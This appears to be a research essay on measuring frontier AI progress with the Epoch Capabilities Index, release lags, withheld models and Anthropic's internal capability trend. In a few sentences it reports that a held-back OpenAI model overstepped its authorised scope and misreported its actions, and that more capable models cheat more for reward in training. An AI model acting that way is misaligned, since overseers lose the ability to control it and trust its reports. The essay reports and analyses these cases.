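| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |

Comparing only GPT-4 and GPT-5 shows a single jump of 24 points. When the nine models between them are included, the largest step is 6.6 points, and more than half of the total gain falls in the six months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1.

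AI Impacts' method needs an earlier trend, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone are not enough. The next whole-numbered GPT, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September 2026 with a score of 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Scores rose 9.9 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so Astra's 16-point gain over GPT-5 equals 1.6 years of progress at that rate. The gain took 1.1 years, so the discontinuity is about half a year. Someone who saw only these three models would conclude that something changed between August 2025 and September 2026, but in the full record the change appears in late 2024.

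Milder thinning also distorts the size of jumps. Keeping every second record, starting with GPT-4, puts o1 directly after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The step is then 12.7 points, or 3.7 years by AI Impacts' method, compared with two years for o1-mini in the full record. Keeping the other half splits the rise into steps of 7.8 and 8.0 points. Thinning inflated the jump in both cases because it merged several quick gains into one while leaving the slow trend before them unchanged.

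The same exercise can be limited to OpenAI's models, seven of which beat the company's previous best score between GPT-4 and GPT-5. One of them, o1-mini, came 37 days after an updated GPT-4o, which scored 129.1, and beat it by 7.6 points. OpenAI's earlier models had gained only about 2 points a year, so the jump comes out at 3.6 years. The jump is smaller in the pooled record because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score falls between those of the two OpenAI models. All of these jump sizes depend on GPT-4's uncertain score, so the differences between them are more reliable than the sizes themselves.

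The same problem arises with Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it set a record of 174, above what the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted. Extended to early November, that trend reaches about 168, so Fable 5.2 is roughly five months ahead of it. Compared with Astra's 166, the new record looks like a jump of 8 points in about two months.

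Another record probably came between Astra and Fable 5.2. On a different index, run by Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 took the lead from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A Google record between them would break the 8 points into smaller steps.

The scale may also have shifted, because Epoch AI has changed its statistical model (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Globaia now gives GPT-4 a score of 122, about 4 points lower than in the older table. If the new method explains the difference, scores from before and after the change should not be plotted on the same line.

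### What charts of record-setters leave out

Charts that show only record scores favour lucky ones. Suppose five models have the same true ability, and each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points. The highest of the five scores will on average be 1.7 points too high, which equals six weeks of progress at 14 points a year. GPT-4 had few rivals when it came out, so there were few chances for a lucky score to set the record. A crowded field has more of these chances, which raises the record slightly. Spread over three years, 1.7 points cannot produce the acceleration that Epoch AI found. But it is about the size of a typical step between records, since the eleven records after o1 raised the best score by an average of 1.8 points each.

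A record score that is partly luck also makes the next model's gain look too small. If three successive models have true scores of 150, 152 and 154, but the middle one is measured at 154, the chart shows a jump of 4 points and then no gain.

None of the eleven record-setters since o1 has a 90% interval that lies wholly above its predecessor's. Small revisions to the scores can therefore easily reverse a single change of leader, although overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal, especially when the models share some of their error. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had taken the record, with 161 against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Fable 5 is 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the table with Epoch AI's count of leaders, and 0.8 points ahead in the later table.

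Refits can even change which models set records. In the edition that Epoch AI used to compare open and closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 156.6 and sets the record in February 2026. In both later editions, it scores below OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which was released two weeks earlier.

The size of a step can change just as much. GPT-5.5 Pro beats GPT-5.4 Pro by 1.6 points in that earlier edition and by 3.2 in the latest of the three. The two models came out 49 days apart, so the expected gain at 14 points a year was 1.9, which puts the step a little below trend in the earlier edition and well above it in the latest.

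Keeping only records also leaves out small and failed steps. Twelve models with ECI scores came out between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none of them is on the chart of overall records. One of the twelve, GPT-4.5, is among the most informative models of the period on whether scale alone produces jumps. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 18 times as much computing power to train it as it had used for GPT-4, and it scored 5 points below the record at the time. It appears in Epoch AI's chart only because that chart keeps a separate line for non-reasoning models.

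Record charts also cannot go down. In June 2023 OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 that scored 4 points lower than the March version, though the intervals overlap. A record chart shows the same longer wait for the next record whether a new model disappoints or no new model appears. It shows how far the best model has come, but gives little information about how reliably a new training run improves on the last.

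Epoch AI's named-release version avoids most of this because it keeps main releases regardless of their scores. It still depends on which models have been tested. When Epoch AI introduced the index, it said that it prioritizes frontier models, which leaves coverage of smaller models less complete.

### What pooling developers gains and costs

Most charts combine all developers into one frontier series, mainly to get more data points. From February 2024 to June 2026, new records in the combined series came 52 days apart on average. OpenAI improved on its own best score about every 62 days, Anthropic every 76 and Google every 92.

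Pooling developers makes the record denser, but by less than one might expect, because a pooled record chart discards every model that beats its own developer's best without beating the leader. Counted separately, the three companies produced 33 models over that period that improved on their own best, while the pooled record contains 17.

Discarding models hides some large steps. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the company's previous best model, released ten weeks earlier, by 8.4 points, one of the larger jumps by any leading developer. In the pooled record, it appears as a gain of 2 points over o1 in fifteen weeks, about half the usual pace.

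A developer behind the frontier can make a jump that does not appear in the pooled record. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps from four to 14 months. At 14 points a year, seven months is about 8 points, so a Chinese developer that far behind would have to jump by more than 8 points to appear on the chart. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored 6.6 points above its V3 model, released 25 days earlier. That jump was as large as o1-mini's, but it is missing from the pooled record because o1 was still 3 points ahead.

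Pooling can also make smooth progress look like a jump. Suppose companies A and B both start at 140 points. A improves by 10 points a year and releases every two months. B improves by 20 points a year but releases only every eight months. After six months, A's latest model scores 145. Two months later, B releases a model that scores 153.3, and the record rises by 8.3 points in two months, a discontinuity of eight months by AI Impacts' method. Both companies improved steadily, and the jump appears only because B improves faster and releases less often. B's own series would show the same release as ordinary progress.

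A new overall leader may also score lower than the previous one on some skills. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads the ECI overall and has a record 170 on the index's mathematics version, but scores 164 on the software-engineering version, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A plot of the overall leader's software-engineering score would therefore fall 3 points when the lead passed from Fable 5.1 to Astra, though no company's models had become worse at programming.

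A separate series for each developer removes these problems and shows the effect of release decisions more directly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and Claude Fable 5, which scored 4.8 points higher, on 9 June. Although Fable 5 is less than a point above GPT-5.5 Pro in the pooled record, in Anthropic's own series it represents four months of progress in twelve days. However, GovAI lists Claude Mythos among the models that selected organisations could already use in the first five months of 2026, so some of the 4.8-point gain may have been made well before the public release.

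## How long models exist before release, and what decides the date

Anthropic's staff could use the first version of Claude Mythos from 24 February 2026, fifteen weeks before Claude Fable 5 went on sale to the public. Few models have such a clear starting date. Developers rarely publish when a model reached its final ability, so most estimates of the release lag rely on remarks, leaks and announcements. These sources refer to different events, and the choice of event can change the estimated lag by months.

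### Dated cases

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders write that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. They give no source, but the figure fits OpenAI's statement at the launch that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022. Seven months is probably too long as a release lag, because OpenAI kept improving the model until March 2023 and Epoch AI's score is for the March version. Nobody outside the company knows what the August version would have scored.

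The only clue to when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, he wrote that Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, which means between late January and late April 2024. The model came out on 20 June, so the lag was two to five months. Amodei did not say whether he meant the June version or the October 2024 update of the same name. He was also arguing that DeepSeek had only matched an older American model, and an early training date helped that argument.

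Claude Mythos has the best-documented dates. The 24 February date comes from *Beware delaying public deployment* on AI Futures Notes, a blog by the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario. Word of the model leaked in March, and Anthropic began a limited release on 7 April. Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) reported that the company considered Mythos too powerful for the public because it had found thousands of unfixed flaws in common software. Anthropic gave a version to certain companies to strengthen their defences. It is less clear when the wait ended. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, the month of Fable 5's release, but in late June AI Futures Notes still counted Mythos itself as unreleased.

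OpenAI's mathematics model existed for an unknown length of time before its public debut. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI briefed journalists on Tuesday 8 September about a mathematical breakthrough by a model the public could not use. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, guesses from the labels on an OpenAI chart that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or another model built on the same pretraining. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so if the guess is right, the ability existed at least ten weeks before release.

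| Model | Earliest known date | What happened then | Public release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | End of training | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | November 2023 | First press reports of the method | 12 September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January to April 2024 | Training | 20 June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | Announcement | 16 April 2025 | About 4 months |
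| Claude Mythos, first version | 24 February 2026 | First internal use | June 2026, by Amodei's account | About 3½ months |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 8 September 2026 | Press briefing | 17 November 2026, if gw is right | At least 10 weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | End of training | None by 5 November 2026 | More than 3 months |

The steady decline in the last column might be smaller or might disappear if the lag were measured from the same event for every model. The table measures from the end of training or the first news of a method for GPT-4 and o1, which overstates their lags, and from OpenAI's own announcements for o3 and the mathematics model, which understates theirs.

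The last row shows another problem, which medical statisticians call censoring. A patient who is still alive when a study ends has a survival time longer than the study recorded, so leaving such patients out underestimates survival. Similarly, an average of completed lags leaves out models that developers are still holding, such as Model 2, including those with the longest waits.

### Two hidden histories of o1

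Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, when the press first reported on Q*, an OpenAI project and the supposed ancestor of the reasoning models, to the release of o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. The ten months are therefore the age of a method, which can be much older than a strong model built with it.

Measured by public release dates, o1-mini's jump in September 2024 equaled about two years of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-4's score as 125.8 instead of 126.2, which makes the earlier rate of progress 3.3 points a year. At that rate, the jump is 1.8 years for o1-mini and 1.6 years for o1-preview, which scored 135.9.

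Suppose that OpenAI already had a model as strong as o1-mini on 12 November 2023 and spent the next ten months making it cheaper and safer. The best public model at that time was the eight-month-old GPT-4, so the gain would be 10.8 points, or 3.3 years of progress, and the discontinuity would be 2.6 years. The jump would be larger than the public one and ten months earlier, and there would be no progress in the summer of 2024.

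Alternatively, OpenAI may have been on the ordinary trend in November 2023, at about 128.0, and climbed steadily to 136.6, gaining 10.3 points a year, or less than 0.9 a month. Monthly tests inside the company would have found no jump, because each month's gain is smaller than the typical error of one score, and no single month's gain would have put OpenAI more than about two months ahead of the old trend. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which set a record of 130.0, OpenAI would have had a model at about 134.

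| OpenAI's best model (ECI) | Early jump | Steady climb | Jump just before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2023 | 136.6 | 128.0 | 128.0 |
| 20 June 2024 | 136.6 | 134.2 | 130.0 |
| 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 136.6 | 136.6 |
| Largest discontinuity | 2.6 years | About 2 months | 1.8 years |

The public chart is the same in all three cases, but some other evidence counts against the early jump. In November 2023, Reuters reported that Q* could solve mathematics problems at a grade-school level, far below what o1-mini could do. An early jump would also mean that OpenAI had an unreleased model at least 6 points better when Anthropic took the record twice in 2024. That is possible, but OpenAI would have given up a large competitive advantage by keeping quiet.

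The steady climb also fits the fact that the models OpenAI released in September 2024 were not its best. When it released o1-preview that month, it also published test results for the full o1, which developers could not use until December. If the full o1 already had its December score of 142.3, the public discontinuity in September would have been about 3.5 years. But if OpenAI's ability began to rise by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for reasoning models, in the month when the Q* reports appeared, it would have reached 143.4 by o1's December date, about a point more than o1 scored. In that case, OpenAI's ability did not jump in September 2024. It had been rising at the faster rate for ten months, and the release made those gains public all at once.

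One coincidence between two numbers doesn't establish this, and the starting date is only the date of a news story. But the coincidence does show that little can be concluded from the height of the September step. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and the acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024, and both dates are based on model release dates.

The step also seems to have been limited to OpenAI. In a late-2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist separates the ECI record by developer and finds that OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. This would make sense if rivals learned of the method late. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI was secretive about reasoning training while wrongly assuming that other companies knew about it. If so, secrecy affected actual progress at other companies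 as well as the public's view of it.

### What decides the date

Competition pushes developers to release models sooner, because a model that would lead the market today may be second in a month. Buck and Anders doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. In the October post, which Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying Mythos.

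Competition can also bunch releases together. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, just before Anthropic's shares began trading. Outsiders can't tell whether either company changed its date because of the other. If companies do time releases to respond to each other, several models that became ready at different times will appear on the chart within days of each other, and the record will jump.

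The cost of running a large model, by contrast, can delay its release. A large model needs more computing power for each answer, and a developer has to divide its chips between customers, its own researchers and the next training run. It may decide to wait for cheaper hardware or train a smaller model to imitate the large one. OpenAI's release of o3 fits this pattern. It announced o3 and the smaller o3-mini together in December 2024, then released o3-mini about a month later and o3 in April 2025. When a smaller version comes out first, the best public score trails the best internal one by more than the release delay alone would suggest, because the public is using a different, weaker model.

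Safety tests can delay a model's release after its abilities are already settled. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it was holding the model back. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it did so because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), OpenAI has since written that it holds models back when it needs more time and that it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. Anthropic is similarly keeping some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve, according to Tech Trenches.

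Governments also affect release dates. AI Futures Notes lists two American interventions from the first half of 2026, export controls that delayed Claude Fable and a restriction that kept GPT-5.6 from the public. It also lists duties that European and Californian law attach to public release, such as evaluations and risk reports. A developer can avoid most of the delay from such rules by using the model only internally, which is the post's main complaint. Its author argues that delaying public release without slowing development widens the gap between the models companies have and those everyone else can see, so that a later release brings a sudden jump in the ability of public models. He accepts that a delay reduces misuse in the short term and says he could easily change his mind.

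A precaution can slow a model's development or only its release, and the two affect a chart of released models differently. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. That delay slows actual progress, and the public will see the slowdown only after the lag between development and release. Holding back a finished model lengthens that lag without slowing actual progress.

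Few outsiders can check either kind of delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The delay itself is fairly credible, though, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, where false statements carry legal risk. Anthropic has also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable models in the first 14 days after training, but an outsider would need the company's internal records to confirm that it keeps this promise.

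### Models that never come out

Some models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, never get a public release date. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) placed the decision to hold it back within a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures catch up. The next Astra released was GPT-6.2, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, the expected gain over 75 days is 2.9 points. An October release of GPT-6.1 would have split that gain into two steps of about 1.4 points. The difference is small compared with the error in the scores, so one missing model has little effect on a trend line, though several in a row would matter more.

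Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, so its public series of large models goes from Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 to the Gemini 4 generation in the autumn. A company might shelve a model because the training run failed or because the model was too capable to release. The gap between public releases is consistent with either explanation, so an analyst can't tell from the gap alone whether progress stalled or continued out of public view.

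The two kinds of missing model bias the record in opposite ways. When companies drop disappointing models, the public record omits failures and training looks more dependable than it is. When they hold back models that are hard to control, the record omits some of the strongest ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on tests, more capable models also become better at cheating to get the reward, so ability and trouble may go together. If companies then withhold the models that cheat most, whether a score is missing depends on the score itself, and the usual statistical corrections for irregular data do not cover that case.

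Public progress can also look smooth because researchers stop early. Greenblatt argues this in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, using the example of ImageNet, an image-recognition test on which the record improved evenly for years although only a handful of inventions mattered. One was batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network as it trains. Removing it would badly hurt modern networks, even after retuning. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt thinks the researchers tuned their system until it beat the record and then published. Other researchers published further gains from the invention over the following years, so a large advance looked like a series of small ones. He acknowledges that residual networks, another ImageNet advance, beat the record by a wide margin.

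The replies to his post accept the mechanism but dispute what follows from it. One commenter argues that such incentives put more points on the curve without making a real discontinuity less likely. Another sees little difference between these incentives and the ones that will apply before AGI, when many people will also be working hard for tiny improvements. A third says ImageNet is a poor example because scores were close to their ceiling, where even a large advance can only move the error rate slightly. This last objection is strong, because a small gain from batch normalisation would then be expected whether or not its inventors stopped early.

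Companies that sell models have weaker reasons than academics had to stop improving a model once it beats the record. A paper only needs to beat the record by any margin, while a company earns more from a clearly better model and can use the extra ability in its own research. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, beat the record by 6.6 points in September 2024. The average step since o1 has been 1.8 points, which could reflect early stopping, but frequent releases from several competing companies would also produce small steps.

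### Whether lags are shrinking or growing

In May 2026 Buck and Anders argued that companies now release models fairly quickly after training and testing them, largely because of competition. They estimated that working inside an AI company was worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and some company staff they asked gave similar figures. This is a guess about all useful private information, including safety methods and company politics, so it is not a measured release lag.

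Their best evidence is the contrast between the early cases and the present, but the table above supports it only weakly. Mythos was already an exception when they wrote. They address it in a footnote, reasoning that outsiders at least had an idea of what the model could do because Anthropic published evaluation results a month after internal use began (six weeks, by the dates above). Those results did give outsiders some warning, but a chart of public models would still have had no entry for Mythos.

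Mills reports the opposite six months later. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told her that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely. Some favour keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

The report has no scores, model names or training dates, and all its sources for the gap are anonymous. Both companies replied on the record without confirming or denying the size of the gap. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company may slow down or hold models back, and that it had delayed pretraining for one model to improve security. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*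 (2026) stresses that neither company has announced a general halt to releases.

Several details partly support the claim. Mills cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. A mathematician at Anthropic presented the proof with the help of a research version of Claude that the public cannot use. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had verified it. The proof is strong evidence of mathematical ability but weak evidence about anything else.

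*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's base models predict text. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the chart has a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. So OpenAI had a better model than its newest product, at least after pretraining, but the measure does not convert into ECI points.

One of Axios's other examples, the unreleased OpenAI model that helped to prove hundreds of mathematical results, may already have been public. gw guesses that it is GPT-6.2 Astra, which had been available for a week when the article appeared. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) noticed that two unreleased Anthropic models share their dates with public ones on a METR chart based on the company's internal version of the ECI. Each pair's scores differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of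 progress at that chart's pace, and dprkay suspects that each pair are checkpoints of the same pretrained model. The chart's highest-scoring unreleased model, which finished training in September or October, may be the kind that Mills's sources had in mind. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR saw, so outsiders can't settle the question.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because one is about time and the other about ability. The gap in ability is the lag multiplied by the rate of progress. At 14 points a year, a three-month lag produces a gap of 3.5 points. If progress inside a company doubles to 28 points a year, the same lag produces a gap of 7 points, more than o1-mini's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Employees could then honestly describe the unreleased models as far more powerful even though the lag had not grown.

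Lags may well have grown too. Buck and Anders predicted that the trend could reverse if AI-accelerated research put one company so clearly ahead that it no longer needed to release models to compete. In late 2026, two close rivals are instead both holding models back, and employees and companies give mostly safety reasons. Whether this lasts depends on how long either company will accept a delay while the other is selling.

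If Buck and Anders are right that the lag before release fell from ten months for o1 to 2.5 months in May 2026, then 20 months of releases covered 27.5 months of progress. The measured rate of 14 points a year was then really about 10. The earlier rate of 6 points was probably too high as well. If the lag fell from seven months for GPT-4 to about three and a half for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the true rate was nearer 5. The rate of progress would then have risen by a factor of 2.1, compared with 2.3 using public release dates, so shorter lags on this scale explain little of the acceleration.

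Changes in release lag explain even less of the steepest recent change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted OpenAI's text-prediction results by release date, leaving the unreleased model out of the fit, and found that improvement has been about seven times faster since February 2026. A shrinking lag could produce that speedup by itself only if OpenAI had cut its lag by more than four years in nine months.

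A growing lag would distort the public record more than a constant one, because it would make progress look slower than it is. If the lag doubled from 2.5 months in May 2026 to five in November, the models released over those six months reflected only 3.5 months of progress. In that case, a rise of 14 points a year in the public record would correspond to a true rate of 24.

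## The laboratories' own capability series

A developer can score a model long before the public can use it, so a company's internal series could avoid the distortions that release dates cause. Anthropic introduced such a series in April 2026 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Several later cards extend the series.

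### How Anthropic scores its models

Anthropic applied Epoch AI's method to more data. Its version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The company puts all the scores in one table and fits them together, as Epoch AI does. Most of the table is empty, because few models from other companies have been run on Anthropic's internal benchmarks. The method can still score a model from whichever benchmarks it has been run on, but the error bars are wider if there are few of them.

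Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores because only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal half of the table to the public half. An error in that connection would mainly shift all the Claude models up or down relative to OpenAI's or Google's. It should affect comparisons between successive Claude models less, because they share many internal tests.

Anthropic treats each setting of a model, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, as a separate model and plots only the highest-scoring setting. It then drops every model that doesn't outscore all earlier Claude models. This rule suits measuring how fast the company's best capability rises, since a mid-sized model released after a larger one would otherwise look like a setback.

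The rule leaves only eight models on the trend line up to Claude Opus 4.6, which starts with Claude 3 Opus in early 2024. A new point therefore arrives about every three months, compared with every 52 days in the pooled public record. Anthropic acknowledges that the number is small but argues that the trend has been steady enough for a meaningful departure to show.

### Why the slope ratio runs from 1.86 to 4.3

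To test for an acceleration, Anthropic chooses a break date, fits one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with a break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The lowest ratio was 1.86, with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, which raises the slope from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. The highest was 4.3, with the break at Opus 4.6, which raises it from 15.7 to 67.4.

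Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, 61 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and no other record-setting Claude model followed it in that time. The later line therefore depends on a single new point. Let b be the old rate, d the time since the break in years, and e the number of points by which the new model stands above the old line. The later line has to climb bd points to keep up with the old trend and e points more to reach the new model, so

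slope ratio = (bd + e) / (bd) = 1 + e / (bd)

In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days after the Mythos card, Anthropic put b at 13.6 points a year and e at 5.8. With those values, a break 61 days back gives a ratio of 3.6 and a break a year back gives 1.4, although the model is equally far above the line in both cases. A break at Opus 4.5, in November 2025, gives 2.2. If Opus 4.6 is on the old trend and the later line must fit it too, the ratio falls to 1.9, close to Anthropic's 1.86.

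The remaining difference, between 3.6 and Anthropic's 4.3, probably comes from changes in the data. A rate of 67.4 points a year over 61 days amounts to 11.3 points, but the figures in the Opus 4.7 card imply 8.1. Anthropic refits every score whenever it adds models or tests, and a shift of three points greatly changes a rate measured over two months.

AI Impacts' measure is steadier because it doesn't depend on a break date. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line, which equals about five months of progress at the old rate. o1-mini's step in 2024 was about as large on the public index but equalled about two years of progress, because earlier progress had been so slow. Anthropic's 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 2.7 points below its score to 3.9 above, so the model could be roughly three to nine months ahead.

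### Counting from the first internal use

All these figures use the announcement date, which for Mythos Preview was 7 April. Anthropic's staff first used an early version of the model on 24 February, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. Using that date instead, with nothing else changed, puts the model 7.4 points above the old line, or six and a half months ahead of it. The slope ratio with a break at Opus 4.6 also rises to 11.4.

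That calculation mixes internal and release dates, because Opus 4.6 must also have existed before its release. A fair comparison needs the internal date of every model on the line, but Anthropic has published only one. The table shows how the ratio depends on the time earlier Claude models spent in internal use before release, assuming that time was the same for all of them.

| Internal use before release, earlier models | Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Later rate, points a year | Slope ratio |
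|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 days | 155 | 11.4 |
| 2 weeks | 33 days | 89 | 6.6 |
| 6 weeks | 61 days | 48 | 3.6 |
| 10 weeks | 89 days | 33 | 2.4 |

Mythos Preview had its limited release six weeks after its first internal use, so assuming the same delay for the other models gives the original answer. Shorter delays seem more likely for them, because Anthropic held Mythos Preview for a day of alignment checks before wide internal use, which it had never done before, and then spent weeks deciding to restrict it.

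Using the 24 February date probably overstates the jump, though. The published score belongs to the final version, and Anthropic kept training the model after its staff began to use it. The model may have reached its final ability at any point in those six weeks.

### Whether the bend lasted

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April and, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), publicly admitted that it was weaker than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the old trend line, within the trend's normal error. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi takes this to mean that Opus 4.7 continued the trend and that Mythos Preview rose above it because it is a larger model. He adds that Anthropic probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay, which would mean its point belongs further left on the chart, and so further above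 the line.

| Model | Date (2026) | AECI | Benchmarks | Position against the old line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 158.9 | | 5.8 points above |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 154.1 | 11 | 1.0 point above |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 155.5 | 11 | On the line |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 | 67 | Above, about as far as Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | Late July | 162.1 | 40 | Above |

The scores come from different editions of the index, which use different numbers of tests. Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Opus 4.8 and 25 for earlier launches. Mythos Preview scored 158.3 on the smaller set and 158.9 in the Mythos 5 card twelve days later, so the editions agree fairly well.

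The strongest Claude that Anthropic's customers could buy stayed on the old trend through 28 May. Twelve days later, Anthropic released Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, and it scored nearly 6 points higher. Most of that increase had already appeared in the company's own series in April.

Mythos 5 was the first real test of whether Anthropic's pace had changed. It scored 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview after 63 days. The gain would have been 2.3 points at the old rate, 5.0 at 28.8 points per year, and 11.6 at 67.4 points per year. Anthropic concluded that the old trend had continued, "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump", and that compounding gains would have put Mythos 5 further from the trend line.

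That conclusion is sound against the steepest rate but weaker against a doubling. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4. If the errors of the two models were independent, the gain between them would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, which is larger than the gap between 2.4 and 5.0. Errors in the same edition of the index partly cancel, so the true uncertainty is probably lower, but a single gain can't rule out a rate twice the old one.

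Opus 5 made the size explanation less convincing. It is the first Opus-class model above the old trend line, and it scored 0.8 points more than Mythos 5. Anthropic calls the picture "not conclusive" and does not read it as a further change of slope. Opus models may now be progressing faster in their own right. Alternatively, Anthropic may have used its larger models to improve the smaller ones, in which case part of Opus 5's score comes from the April jump.

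Opus 5 also shows how much the frontier rule depends on judgement. Anthropic plots it as a non-frontier model, even though its score was the highest the company had measured, because that score is statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. But the intervals of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview also overlap, and Anthropic counted Mythos 5 as a frontier model. Excluding Opus 5 did not help Anthropic's argument. Its gain of 0.8 points in about six weeks is half the old rate, so including it in the fit would have lowered the later slope.

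In September Anthropic reported no further bend in its capability trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the model's ability to speed up internal research is in line with current trends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, rates that model's research abilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1 and again says that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

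By the autumn the slope ratio had settled at the lower end of the first range, at 1.7 in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 document and 1.9 in METR's estimate. A single jump can produce ratios of this size without a lasting change of pace. Suppose that Anthropic's frontier rose by 5.8 points at once in April and otherwise grew by 13.6 points a year, and that further record-setting models followed on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November. A line that starts from the old trend at Opus 4.6 and fits all four models by least squares is 1.75 times as steep as the old trend, or 2.0 times as steep without the November model.

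The slope ratio therefore can't distinguish a one-off step from a faster pace this soon after the step. The ratio will shrink towards 1 over time if April was a single step, and will stay about the same if the pace has changed. Until then, the evidence has to come from the gains between later models. The gains published up to July are at or below the old rate, and Mowshowitz's case for a faster pace rests on the unreleased models in METR's chart.

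### Why Anthropic credits people and not AI

The cause of the bend matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven research that compresses two years of progress into one. A slope ratio of 2 or more would look like such a compression unless something else explained it. In April, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI-driven research did not cause the bend, but said it was less confident than for any earlier model.

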